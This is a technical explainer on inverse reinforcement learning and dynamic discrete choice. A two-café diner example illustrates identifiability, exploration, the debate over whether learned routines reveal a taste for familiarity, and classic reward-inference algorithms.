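# Inferring an Agent's Preferences from Its Behaviour: Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the Appearance of Familiarity-Seeking

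## What does it mean to infer preferences from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, values by watching what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a numerical score for the agent's actions, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer sees the behaviour and tries to infer the reward. Dynamic discrete choice, a parallel field in economics, uses almost the same mathematics. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives examples from both fields: labour economists observe workers choosing between job offers, marketing analysts use purchase histories, and engineers record expert pilots and drivers.

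An agent that keeps doing the same thing may value repetition or predictability for its own sake, or it may simply have learned which option gives the most reward. The two can look identical from outside, so it is hard to infer a preference for repetition from repeated behaviour.

The problem of inferring preferences from behaviour is older than the term "inverse reinforcement learning". Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, worked back from an optimal policy to the criterion behind it in some simple cases. Rudolf Kalman made the first detailed analysis, for one class of control problems, in 1964, according to the short history in *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020). Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998. Russell's version assumed a record of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances,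 which many observers don't have.

### The two cafés

A diner leaves the office at noon each day and stops at a corner. The left street leads to café A, where the meal is good with probability 0.7. The right street leads to café B, where it is good with probability 0.5.

Most IRL research describes such a situation as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) sets out the standard parts. A *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses, here standing at the corner at noon. An *action* is something the agent can do there, here turning left or right. The *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state after each action. In this case, the diner is back at the corner the next noon whichever street she took. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A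 *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always turn left" and "turn left nine days in ten" are both policies.

The *reward function* is a number for each state and action that measures how much the agent values it at that moment. Suppose the diner counts a good meal as 1 and a bad meal as 0. Turning left then has an average reward of 0.7 and turning right 0.5. Strictly, her reward depends on the meal, which comes after the turn. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that averaging over what follows an action loses nothing while the environment stays fixed. (It starts to matter when the environment changes.)

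Agents usually care about later rewards too, but less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward $t$ days away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a good meal ten days from now is worth about a third of a good meal today. The *value function* adds everything up. It is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a policy $\pi$:

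$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right], \quad s_0 = s.$$

For the diner who always turns left, this is 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 0.7 and so on, which comes to 7. For one who always turns right, it comes to 5.

Reward and value are easy to confuse, and much of the difficulty of IRL comes from the difference between them. An agent will accept a low reward now if the action leads to better rewards later. The observer sees only the choice, which reflects both immediate and future rewards. Cao and colleagues call separating the two the fundamental challenge of the field.

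### Finding out which café is better

So far the diner has known the odds, but a newcomer to the neighbourhood has to learn them by eating there. This is a *bandit problem*, a repeated choice among options whose average rewards the agent does not know. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Each choice gives the agent a reward and a little information about the chosen option, but does not change the options.

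The newcomer faces a conflict between *exploration*, choosing an option to learn about it, and *exploitation*, choosing whatever has looked best so far. If she explores too little, she may settle on the worse café. Suppose she tries each café once and afterwards always goes where her average has been higher. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, she gets a bad meal at A and a good one at B. A's average is then zero and B's can never fall to zero, so she never returns to A and never discovers her mistake. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the two fields, describes a simple remedy, which is to take the best-looking option most of the time and another one at random on a small fraction of occasions. The drawback is that her exploratory lunches at the worse café will be worse on average.

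A sensible learner therefore explores a lot at first and less later. A *settled agent* is one that has largely stopped exploring and repeats the actions it has learned to prefer. An observer who arrives at that stage sees a diner turn left day after day, but has missed the exploration through which she learned to prefer turning left.

### Optimal and soft-optimal agents

An *optimal* agent always takes an action of the highest value. If the diner is optimal and knows the odds, she turns left every day. She would do the same if café A's chance of a good meal were 0.51 or 0.99. Her behaviour shows that she values left at least as much as right, but not how large the difference is. It does not rule out indifference, since someone who did not care which café she ate in could also turn left every day.

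Real agents are less consistent, and this turns out to help the observer. A *soft-optimal* agent (also called Boltzmann-rational) chooses better actions more often, but not always, in exponential proportion to their value. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and carrying on as usual afterwards, so that

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The probability of each action then follows the *softmax* formula:

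$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\lambda\right)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how loosely choices follow values. The diner's future is the same whichever way she turns at the corner, so only the difference of 0.2 between the two lunches affects her choice. She turns left on 88% of days when $\lambda = 0.1$, but on only 60%, close to chance, when $\lambda = 0.5$. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, her behaviour approaches that of an optimal agent.

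There are two common explanations for the randomness in the diner's choices. Economists usually suppose that she picks her best option every day, but has reasons that the observer cannot see, such as a craving or a colleague to avoid. If those private reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, her choices follow the softmax formula exactly. Machine-learning researchers more often suppose that the agent gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. Kang proves that the two accounts, once put on the same scale, produce the same choices with the same probabilities, so no record of states and actions can separate them. Rawat and Rust find the second account odd as a description of people, and it is hard to see why anyone would care how random her own choices are. This objection comes from outside the data.

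### Too little data, and data that cannot help

An observer at the corner has to estimate the policy and then infer the reward from it, two tasks that Cao and colleagues treat separately.

The observer can do the first job as accurately as they like just by watching for enough days. They count the left turns and divide by the number of days. If the true figure is 88%, the typical error is about 6.5 percentage points after 25 days and about 0.65 after 2,500.

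Waiting longer doesn't help the observer with some parts of the second job. From a frequency of 88% the observer can work out that the gap in value between left and right is twice $\lambda$, but a gap of 0.2 with $\lambda = 0.1$ fits as well as a gap of 2 with $\lambda = 1$. (Many of the theorems in this field avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows $\lambda$.) Even with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, the diner who wants good food behaves the same way as one who is indifferent to food but gets a reward of 0.2 from walking down the left street, perhaps for its trees. The second diner's rewards are 0.2 for left and 0 for right, and the first diner's are 0.7 and 0.5, so the gap is the same and so is the policy. Kang makes the general point that if two reward functions produce the same behaviour, they produce the same data, and no method that uses only those data can tell them apart.

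A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, and *partly identifiable* if unlimited data would narrow the candidates but leave more than one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes rewards as in general only partly identifiable. The corner is an example. An observer who knows $\lambda$ can rule out every reward function under which right is as good as left, but a great many others remain.

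*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of ignorance by how much the agent's policy would shift if some component of its reward changed slightly. The less the policy would shift, the more demonstrations the observer needs to estimate that component, and if it would not shift at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment is enough. For example, if the diner's reward for both streets rose by the same amount, she would still turn left on 88% of days, so watching her choose between them can't reveal the change.

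### Four explanations of a repeated choice

The example of the diner who likes trees is a little contrived. Someone might turn left on 88% of days for any of four more ordinary reasons, which people tend to blur together when they talk about "liking what you know".

The simplest explanation for her regular visits to café A is that she likes the outcome. She wants a good meal, A is more likely to provide one, and the repetition is a by-product. If B became the better café and she knew it, she would go to B just as regularly.

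She might instead like familiarity itself, rating the two cafés equally but getting an extra 0.2 from doing the usual thing. This *familiarity reward* can be for doing what one has often done, such as turning left (action familiarity), or for being where one has often been, such as at a particular table at A (state familiarity). In either case, the state must include a record of past lunches as well as "standing at the corner", because the reward depends on that record. If the record contains many left turns, one lunch elsewhere barely changes it, and she goes left on about 88% of days, like the diner who cares about food.

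Habit, by contrast, need not involve valuing anything. Suppose that on 76 days in 100 the diner turns left out of habit while thinking about work, and on the other 24 she tosses a coin. She will also go left on 88 days, on average. Psychologists call a tendency to repeat past choices regardless of their results *perseveration*. This tendency is part of how she chooses, so a reward function that includes a fondness for the left street describes a preference she does not have.

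The last explanation is that trying something else takes effort or carries risk. She has no view on which café cooks better, but lunch at B means an unfamiliar menu and some chance of wasting the hour, and she counts these drawbacks as a loss of 0.2. This explanation is the easiest to mistake for a love of the familiar. To tell them apart, suppose a friend who knows B well offers to order for her and to pay for a replacement if the food is bad. She would then have no reason to prefer A if she had only been avoiding the effort and risk, but she would still have one if she enjoys the familiar.

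Nothing stops several of these from being true of the same person at once, which is probably the usual case.

### Why the reward matters if the behaviour is already known

A copy of the diner's policy is enough to predict her next lunch at this corner, but it may no longer be enough if something changes. Suppose the cafés swap premises overnight, so that the right street now leads to A, and a notice of the swap is posted at the corner. The copied policy still gives an 88% chance of turning left. The diner who cares about food will mostly turn right, and so will the one who was avoiding a strange menu, since the menu she knows has moved. The diner with a habit will mostly turn left, at least for a while. The choice of the diner who enjoys familiarity depends on whether she was attached to the street or to the café.

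This is why researchers are interested in rewards. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the observation that a reward function carries over to new conditions better than a policy does, because even a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless without changing what the agent wants. Villin and colleagues make the same claim but qualify it with "in principle", which is fair because the advantage depends on having recovered the right reward.

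Rawat and Rust give an example from tax policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour offers almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish households' preferences from how they owned and traded cars under the existing tax, and used those preferences to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A model used this way has to capture why households behave as they do as well as what they do. A household that keeps its old car because changing cars is a nuisance may respond to a tax cut quite differently from one that is fond of the old car. Rawat and Rust warn that if an analyst fills gaps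 in the data with a wrong assumption about rewards, the model can fit existing behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions for a new policy.

The claim that people would be "better off" depends on the recovered reward even more than the predictions do. If the city closes the left street and café A with it, the diner who cares about food loses, on average, a fifth of a good meal per lunch, while the diner who went there purely out of habit loses nothing she valued.

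## Why does an agent that has finished learning look as if it likes predictability?

In 2019 Gordon Worley, who writes about making artificial intelligence serve human values, proposed that all human values come down to minimising prediction error. On this theory the brain is a hierarchy of control systems that, like thermostats, compare what they sense with a target. They produce a good signal when the two match closely and a bad one when they don't. The theory has some intuitive support. Familiar things tend to feel good, people feel a loss when familiar things change, and unpredictable people can seem creepy. The diner's daily walk to café A would fit the theory, since the café now rarely surprises her.

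In the discussion that followed, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, raised several objections, one of which doesn't depend on any view about the brain. Almost any agent that learns, whatever it values, will look as if it seeks predictability once it knows its surroundings well, because it repeats earlier actions and steers towards the same situations as usual. In Demski's example, a person may eat the same few dishes every week because they have found the ones they enjoy most and rotate among them for variety. An observer may conclude that this person likes familiarity, even if the person claims to like variety.

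### The premises

The argument needs four assumptions about the agent and its surroundings:

1. The agent prefers some results to others. It does not matter which.
2. It learns from experience which actions lead to the results it prefers.
3. It explores less as it learns more.
4. Its tastes and surroundings stay the same, so whatever was best last month is still best this month.

An agent that has finished learning will repeat itself. An observer who knows what it does, but not why, will see many familiar actions in familiar places.

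Learning is the most demanding of these assumptions, because the agent must work out which earlier actions deserve credit for a good result. Demski, in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, finds this difficulty in many settings, including elections in which voters judge candidates on their track records. The diner's problem is easy because each lunch follows directly from one turn at the corner.

The diner's routine is only weak evidence that she likes familiarity. Suppose the observer starts with a 20% belief that she does. If she likes familiarity, she will settle into a routine with probability 0.99. If she doesn't, the probability is still 0.95, because she will find out which café is better. Seeing the routine should therefore raise the observer's belief from 20% to just under 21%.

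Demski argued that observers easily overestimate how much agents in general value familiarity itself, and so should be a little suspicious when they conclude that people value it highly. Demski did not deny that people get some pleasure from it, and later made a similar point about money. In an economy that runs on money, even someone who wanted as little to do with it as possible would have to earn and spend some, so money-seeking behaviour is a poor guide to how much anyone values money.

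The same reasoning may partly explain why people confuse "good" with "normal" and "bad" with "weird", a habit that seems to favour Worley's theory. People tend to improve their common practices over time, so what is common is often good. Someone who noticed this could come to treat "common" and "good" as the same thing without valuing commonness.

### Ten thousand lunches

How repetitive does a sensible learner become? The *upper-confidence-bound rule* is a standard way of deciding when to explore. Each noon the diner gives each café a score, which is its average so far plus a bonus that is larger the less she knows about it. She goes to the café with the higher score:

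$$\text{score}_i = \bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the share of good meals she has had at café $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times she has been there, and $t$ is the number of lunches so far. The bonus allows for error in the average. After three lunches at B, she can't rule out that B is much better than its average so far, but after three hundred she nearly can. The logarithm slowly raises the bonus of a café she isn't visiting, so she always goes back eventually, unlike the newcomer who had one bad meal at A and never returned.

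Once she has eaten at A thousands of times, A's bonus is tiny and its score is close to 0.7. B's average is about 0.5, so she returns to B only when its bonus reaches the gap of 0.2. Write $\Delta$ for the gap and $T$ for the total number of lunches. Setting B's bonus equal to the gap and solving for the number of visits gives

$$n_B \approx \frac{2\ln T}{\Delta^2}.$$

For 10,000 lunches this is 18.4 divided by 0.04, or about 460 visits to B, so more than 95% of her visits go to A. The estimate for B is too high because it ignores A's remaining bonus of about 0.04. Including that bonus lowers the number to about 310, or 3%.

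She also becomes more repetitive with time, even though nothing in her reward favours doing the usual thing. By the same calculation, she visits B only about 60 times in her next 10,000 lunches, so somebody who bet every day that she would turn left would lose about six bets in a thousand.

(Ten thousand office lunches take about 40 years, so nobody should read this as a timetable for people. A computer program can make that many choices in a moment.)

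### A diner who enjoys novelty

The upper-confidence-bound diner uses her bonus only to choose between cafés, and she doesn't enjoy novelty itself. A different diner might know the odds at both cafés from the start, and so have nothing to learn, but enjoy whatever is new to her. On her $n$th visit to a café, she gets an extra reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is worth as much as a good meal on her first visit to each café, half as much on her fourth, and a tenth as much on her hundredth.

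She goes to B as long as the extra novelty there makes up for the worse food, which means as long as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_B}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_A}} > 0.2.$$

Novelty at A eventually fades to almost nothing, and novelty at B falls to 0.2 on the 25th visit, so after about 25 lunches at B she has no reason to go back. Looking further ahead would not change her choices. What she gets from a café falls with each visit and doesn't change while she is away, so she gains nothing by saving a visit for later. If she enjoyed novelty three times as much, she would still stop going to B, but after about 225 visits, because the limit grows with the square of the bonus.

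The table gives approximate figures for both diners, leaving out the luck of individual meals.

| Lunches so far | Visits to B, upper-confidence-bound diner | Visits to B, novelty-loving diner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 310 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 24 |

With these numbers, the diner who loves novelty is more repetitive than the other. An observer who arrived after 1,000 lunches and ranked the two by their apparent love of routine would get the order wrong. Nothing on this corner is new to the novelty-lover any more, but her taste for novelty would show again on a street where a new café opened every month.

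### Worley's reply

Worley answered that a brain built to minimise prediction error could still enjoy surprises. Surprise would be bad in itself, but some control systems might expect a certain amount of it and send a good signal when it came. Exploration could work similarly. One system would track how many error signals the others sent and, if there were too few, send a bad signal of its own, which a person would feel as restlessness. After enough uneventful lunches at A, the diner would grow restless and try B.

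Another participant suggested that agents look like error-minimisers when they exploit what they know, but not when they explore. Worley agreed that behaviour looks this way from outside, but Worley's theory requires that exploration, too, be made of parts that minimise error.

Worley had explained how a taste for surprise might arise in an error-minimising brain, but Demski replied that this answered a different objection. Demski had argued that competent agents do many things that look like error minimisation, whatever their goals, so this behaviour is poor evidence that the brain works by minimising error. Worley's explanation does not address that argument.

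Demski also doubted that the restlessness mechanism would work, because the rest of the system would be avoiding surprise and would overwhelm it. The novelty bonus illustrates this simply. Suppose the diner's dislike of unfamiliarity lowers her reward by $1/\sqrt{n}$ on her $n$th visit to a café, and her curiosity raises it by $1/\sqrt{n}$. The two cancel, and she chooses as if she had neither. She will visit B more often than her interest in food alone would lead her to only if her curiosity outweighs her dislike. Reinforcement-learning researchers often reward their agents for unpredictability, and Demski thought evolution was more likely to have done the same than the reverse.

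Demski admitted to overstating this a little, since human curiosity probably isn't a drive to maximise surprise. It may instead follow *learning progress*, the rate at which prediction error is falling. People soon tire of television static, which they can never learn to predict, and of patterns they have already mastered. They enjoy music that keeps setting up expectations and breaking them. A diner with this kind of curiosity would find B interesting while she was still working out how good it was, then lose interest and settle at A like the others.

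Participants also disagreed about the word "prediction". Worley allowed that evolution fixes, or nearly fixes, some of the brain's predictions. A person whose brain "predicts" a full stomach keeps registering an error until they eat. One participant pointed out that if you change your model to fit the world you have a prediction, but if you change the world to fit your model you have an intention. Worley was content to call these fixed predictions "set points", the engineering term for a thermostat's target. This clears up the confusion but weakens the theory somewhat. If the set points can be anything, the theory fits a diner whether she wants good food, novelty or routine, so her behaviour at the corner can't be evidence for it.

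Worley did not want to rely on behaviour anyway. Worley complained, among other things, that inverse reinforcement learning has to make a large inference from outside to hidden values, and hoped that better brain measurements would test the theory more directly. *Values, Valence, and Alignment* later described predictive coding, the account of the brain behind the proposal, as useful but not central. Its central claim was that values are rooted in valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (Worley, 2020) started from the premise that people are confused about what human values are, and kept minimised prediction error as a best guess about valence.

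### Where the argument weakens

The claim about "almost any learning agent" has many exceptions. Some agents never settle, and others settle into behaviour that doesn't look like a routine.

An agent can keep exploring two nearly equal options for a very long time, because the number of visits needed to tell them apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. If café A's chance of a good meal were 0.52 and B's 0.50, the upper-confidence-bound diner would still make about 35% of her first 10,000 visits to B. A soft-optimal agent with a large $\lambda$ may never settle on one option, however well it knows them.

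Unpredictable changes in the surroundings have a similar effect. Suppose the cafés keep hiring and losing cooks, so that old meals are a poor guide to new ones, and the diner ignores everything more than 100 lunches ago. She then always chooses like someone who has had only 100 lunches, so by the figures in the table she keeps going to B on about 29% of days. Regular changes matter much less. If A closes every Monday, she learns to go to B on Mondays, and her week is as predictable as before.

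An agent that tires of repetition can be predictable without appearing to love the familiar. Suppose the diner values lunch 0.3 less if she ate at the same café the day before. A second day at A is then worth 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 she would get at B, so she goes to B. The next day A is worth 0.7 again and a second day at B only 0.2, so she returns to A, and she goes on alternating for ever. An observer who only counts her turns finds half to the left and half to the right, as if she were tossing a coin, but one who remembers where she went yesterday can predict every turn. Demski's eater who rotates among favourite dishes also values variety and is just as easy to predict.

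In some games, an agent does best by learning to be unpredictable. Suppose the diner now cares only about eating alone, and a talkative colleague cares only about finding her. If she favours the left street, the colleague will wait at A. If she alternates, the colleague will notice and get there first. Her best policy is to choose a street by tossing a coin every noon, and the better she understands the situation, the more closely she will follow that policy. Even after she has finished learning, no observer can expect to guess her next turn correctly more than half the time.

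An agent can sometimes predict its own behaviour when an observer can't. In a later version of the argument, Demski said that a highly competent agent's activity will be highly predictable *to that agent*. Suppose the diner sees both menus each morning and can tell from them whether lunch will be good. She goes to A whenever A will be good or neither will, and to B when only B will be good. She therefore turns left on 85% of days and right on 15%, and knows which way she will turn once she has read the menus. To someone who hasn't seen them, the right turns look like whims. Economists use private reasons like hers to explain choices that look random. Similarly, a spectator may be confident that a strong chess player will win without being able to guess the player's next move.

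These cases limit how often the argument applies, but they don't help an observer who does find a routine. (The diner's years of trying things out may say more about her tastes, if anyone kept a record of them.)

### Why this café and not the other?

A taste for familiarity can explain why a pattern persists but not why that particular pattern arose, because nothing is familiar at first. Suppose a diner choosing between cafés A and B cares only about going where she has been most often. She picks her first café by chance and keeps going back. Half of all such diners would end up at B, and the chance that ten of them, choosing independently, would all settle at A is 1 in 1,024. If A had the better food, ten diners who wanted good food and kept checking both cafés would very probably all end up there. So if an observer knows from some other source that A's food is better, a crowd of regulars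 at A is evidence that food had something to do with it, although it is little evidence of what keeps any one of them there now.

Most people presumably care about both. Suppose the diner gets a reward of $f$ for returning to the café she went to the day before, on top of her reward for the food. If she is already at A, she will stay there whether $f$ is zero or positive, so an observer learns nothing about $f$ from her loyalty to A.

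Loyalty to B would be more revealing. Suppose she ate her early lunches at B, now knows the odds at both cafés, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If she stays at B for good, her total discounted reward is $5 + 10f$. If she switches to A for good, she gets better food but loses the familiarity reward for the first day, for a total of $7 + 9f$. Staying is better only if $f$ is greater than 2, which means that one day's familiarity would have to be worth more than two good meals. A mild fondness for routine would therefore not keep a far-sighted diner at the worse café. An observer who finds her there should first ask whether she knows how good A is, and whether she is thinking about the choice at all.

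A taste for predictable *meals*, by contrast, favours a particular café from the start. At A, someone who always guesses "good" is wrong on three days in ten. At B, any guess is wrong on five days in ten. A diner who hated surprises at lunch would choose A, as would one who wanted good food, but they agree only because of these particular probabilities. If the chances of a good meal were 0.5 at A and 0.3 at B, A would still have the better food, but B would be easier to predict, since a guess of "bad" would be wrong on only three days in ten. The diner who hated surprises would then choose B, while the one who wanted good food would still choose A.

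## How does inverse reinforcement learning turn behaviour into a reward function?

An IRL method starts with a record of states and actions, and usually a description of how the environment responds to each action. To infer a reward from these, the observer must also assume something about how the agent chooses. Even then, many rewards fit the same policy, so each method needs a way to choose among them. Cao and colleagues trace this problem back to Russell's 1998 paper. An observer's conclusion about whether a diner likes familiarity therefore depends on the method as well as on her lunches.

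### Inequalities for an optimal diner

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the simplest case, in which the observer knows the agent's whole policy and assumes that it is optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the conditions that the reward must then satisfy. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a list $r$ with one number per state. Let $P_*$ be the table of transition probabilities under the agent's own actions. The value of each state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so

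$$v = r + \gamma P_* v, \quad \text{which gives} \quad v = (I - \gamma P_*)^{-1} r.$$

If the policy is optimal, no other action $a$ leads to better states on average. Writing $P_a$ for the transition probabilities under that action, this means that

$$(P_* - P_a)(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1} r \ge 0$$

in every state. These are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, which a computer can handle easily.

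The diner example has three states: the corner, lunch at A and lunch at B. Both lunches lead back to the corner, so later rewards cancel, and for someone who always turns left the inequalities reduce to $r_A \ge r_B$. Any constant reward satisfies this, including zero everywhere. To avoid such uninformative answers, Ng and Russell looked for the reward that maximises the margin in value between the agent's action and the next best one, summed over all states, minus a penalty of $\eta$ times the total size of the rewards. The penalty favours simple answers. Every reward must also stay between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, because otherwise scaling up all the rewards could increase the margin without limit.

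At the corner, this means maximising

$$(r_A - r_B) - \eta\left(|r_A| + |r_B| + |r_{\text{corner}}|\right).$$

If $\eta$ is below 1, the solution is $r_A = r_{\max}$ and $r_B = -r_{\max}$. If $\eta$ is above 1, every reward is zero. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\eta$ below 1, the observer concludes that A is better by 2, when the true gap is 0.2. The diner's behaviour shows only that the diner prefers A, so the size of the inferred gap comes from the observer's choice of $r_{\max}$.

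Zhu and colleagues suggest setting the penalty just below the level at which all the rewards become zero. They tested the method on a 16-by-16 grid, giving it the complete optimal policy. The best policy under the recovered reward agreed with the original policy on 94% of squares.

Real records are harder to handle because choices are often inconsistent. If the diner turns right even once, an observer who assumes she is optimal must add the constraint $r_B \ge r_A$, which makes the two cafés exactly equal. Ninety left turns and ten right turns would then count as indifference. Zhu and colleagues avoid this in some cases by dividing the record into segments, each with its own goal. This suits an animal working through a series of subgoals better than a diner who occasionally acts on a whim.

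### Copying an expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but did not think they could write down a reward function for driving well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked how a program could learn to do as well as an expert by watching. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a state that the observer lists in advance, such as being in the middle lane or having just hit another car. If $\phi(s)$ is the list of features and $w$ the unknown weights, then $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

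$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right].$$

The value of the policy is simply $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore equally good whatever the weights, and a learner that matches the expert's totals will do as well as the expert. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature expectations.
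2. Find the weights, of limited size, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Suppose the diner goes to A on 90% of days, the features are "lunch at A" and "lunch at B", and $\gamma = 0.9$. Her discounted totals are 9 for A and 1 for B. The algorithm might start with "always turn right", whose totals are 0 and 10. The weights that best separate the diner from this policy favour A, and the best policy under those weights is "always turn left", with totals 10 and 0. No weights now make the diner score higher than both policies, because always turning left scores higher than she does if A is worth more, and always turning right does if B is worth more. The margin is therefore zero, and the algorithm stops.

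The learner then mixes the two policies by tossing a weighted coin once. With probability 0.9 it always turns left, and otherwise it always turns right. Its expected totals are 9 and 1, but neither policy behaves like the diner from day to day, and under the final weights the cafés are equally good. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their guarantee depends on matching the totals and that the algorithm may not recover the true reward. That is acceptable for a driving program, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the diner likes.

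Their guarantee also covers limited data. With $k$ features,

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough for the learner to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's total reward with probability $1-\delta$.

### Maximum entropy

Many different mixtures of policies can match the same totals, and some of them favour particular routes for no reason in the data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the distribution over whole paths that matches the expert's feature totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible. "Spread out" means having the highest *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty. When the environment has no randomness of its own, the probability of a path $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$ is

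$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

The observer then looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. This means maximising the log-likelihood, the sum of $\log P(\zeta \mid \theta)$ over the record. Per recorded path, its slope is

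$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

the average feature totals in the record minus the totals that the current weights predict. If the agent visits something more often than predicted, the observer raises its weight.

Each lunch can be treated as a path with one feature, equal to 1 at A and 0 at B. If 90% of visits go to A, the slope is 0.9 minus the share the model predicts. When the weight $\theta$ is 0, the model predicts 50%, so the slope is 0.4 and the weight rises. When $\theta$ is 3, the model predicts 95%, so the slope is negative and the weight falls. The weight settles at $\log 9$, or about 2.2, where the model predicts exactly 90%.

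That number is the reward gap in units of choice noise (the gap divided by $\lambda$), because the model sets $\lambda$ to 1. Unlike the answer from Ng and Russell's method, it depends on how often the diner goes to A. This requires assuming that her visits to B measure how weakly she prefers A.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their road network had over 300,000 segments, so they calculated expected visits by working backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start, without listing every route. On journeys held out of the training data, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72% for a model that always chose the fastest route.

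The taxi study also shows how the choice of features limits what an observer can find. Its 22 features described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. None recorded how often a driver had used a road before. If some drivers preferred streets they knew, the method would either miss that preference or attribute it to something else, such as a dislike of left turns.

### A probability for each reward

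The methods so far produce one reward, or a policy. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead combined the observer's prior beliefs about the reward with the evidence of the agent's actions to give a probability to every candidate:

$$P(r \mid \text{data}) \propto P(r) \prod_{i} \frac{\exp\left(Q^*(s_i, a_i)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a}\exp\left(Q^*(s_i, a)/\lambda\right)}.$$

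Here $Q^*$ is the value of an action if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. The product is the probability of the recorded actions if the agent chooses each one by the softmax formula.

Suppose an observer thinks that the diner's gap between A and B is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 4 units of choice noise. After nine left turns in ten lunches, the probabilities of those gaps are about 2%, 70% and 28%. After 90 in 100, nearly all the probability is on 2. In larger problems nobody can calculate the probability of every reward, so Ramachandran and Amir used a sampling algorithm called PolicyWalk, which moves among possible rewards and visits the more probable ones more often. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a successor, ValueWalk.

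A probability distribution shows how uncertain the observer is, but observing more lunches cannot remove all of that uncertainty. If a taste for good food and a taste for routine predict the same choices, an observer who starts at 80% for food and 20% for routine will still hold those probabilities after 10,000 lunches.

Ziebart and colleagues also objected that this choice rule can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose there are three such routes, and two of them share a road out of the starting point before they split. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the softmax formula at each junction, using the value of the best route onwards, gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. An observer who assumes one model when the driver follows the other would infer a preference for or against the shared road that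 the driver doesn't have.

### The economists' version

Economists were estimating rewards from choices well before these algorithms appeared. Kang describes two classic methods from dynamic discrete choice. One is John Rust's 1987 *nested fixed-point* method, in which the analyst guesses a reward, solves the agent's whole planning problem for that guess, and compares the predicted choices with the real ones. The analyst then adjusts the guess and repeats this until the observed choices are as probable as possible. Rust used the method to study when a bus company replaced its engines.

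Solving the planning problem for every guess is slow. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid this by estimating differences in value directly from how often each action is chosen. Under the Gumbel assumption, the difference in value between two actions, in units of choice noise, is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the diner, this is $\log(0.9/0.1) = \log 9$ again.

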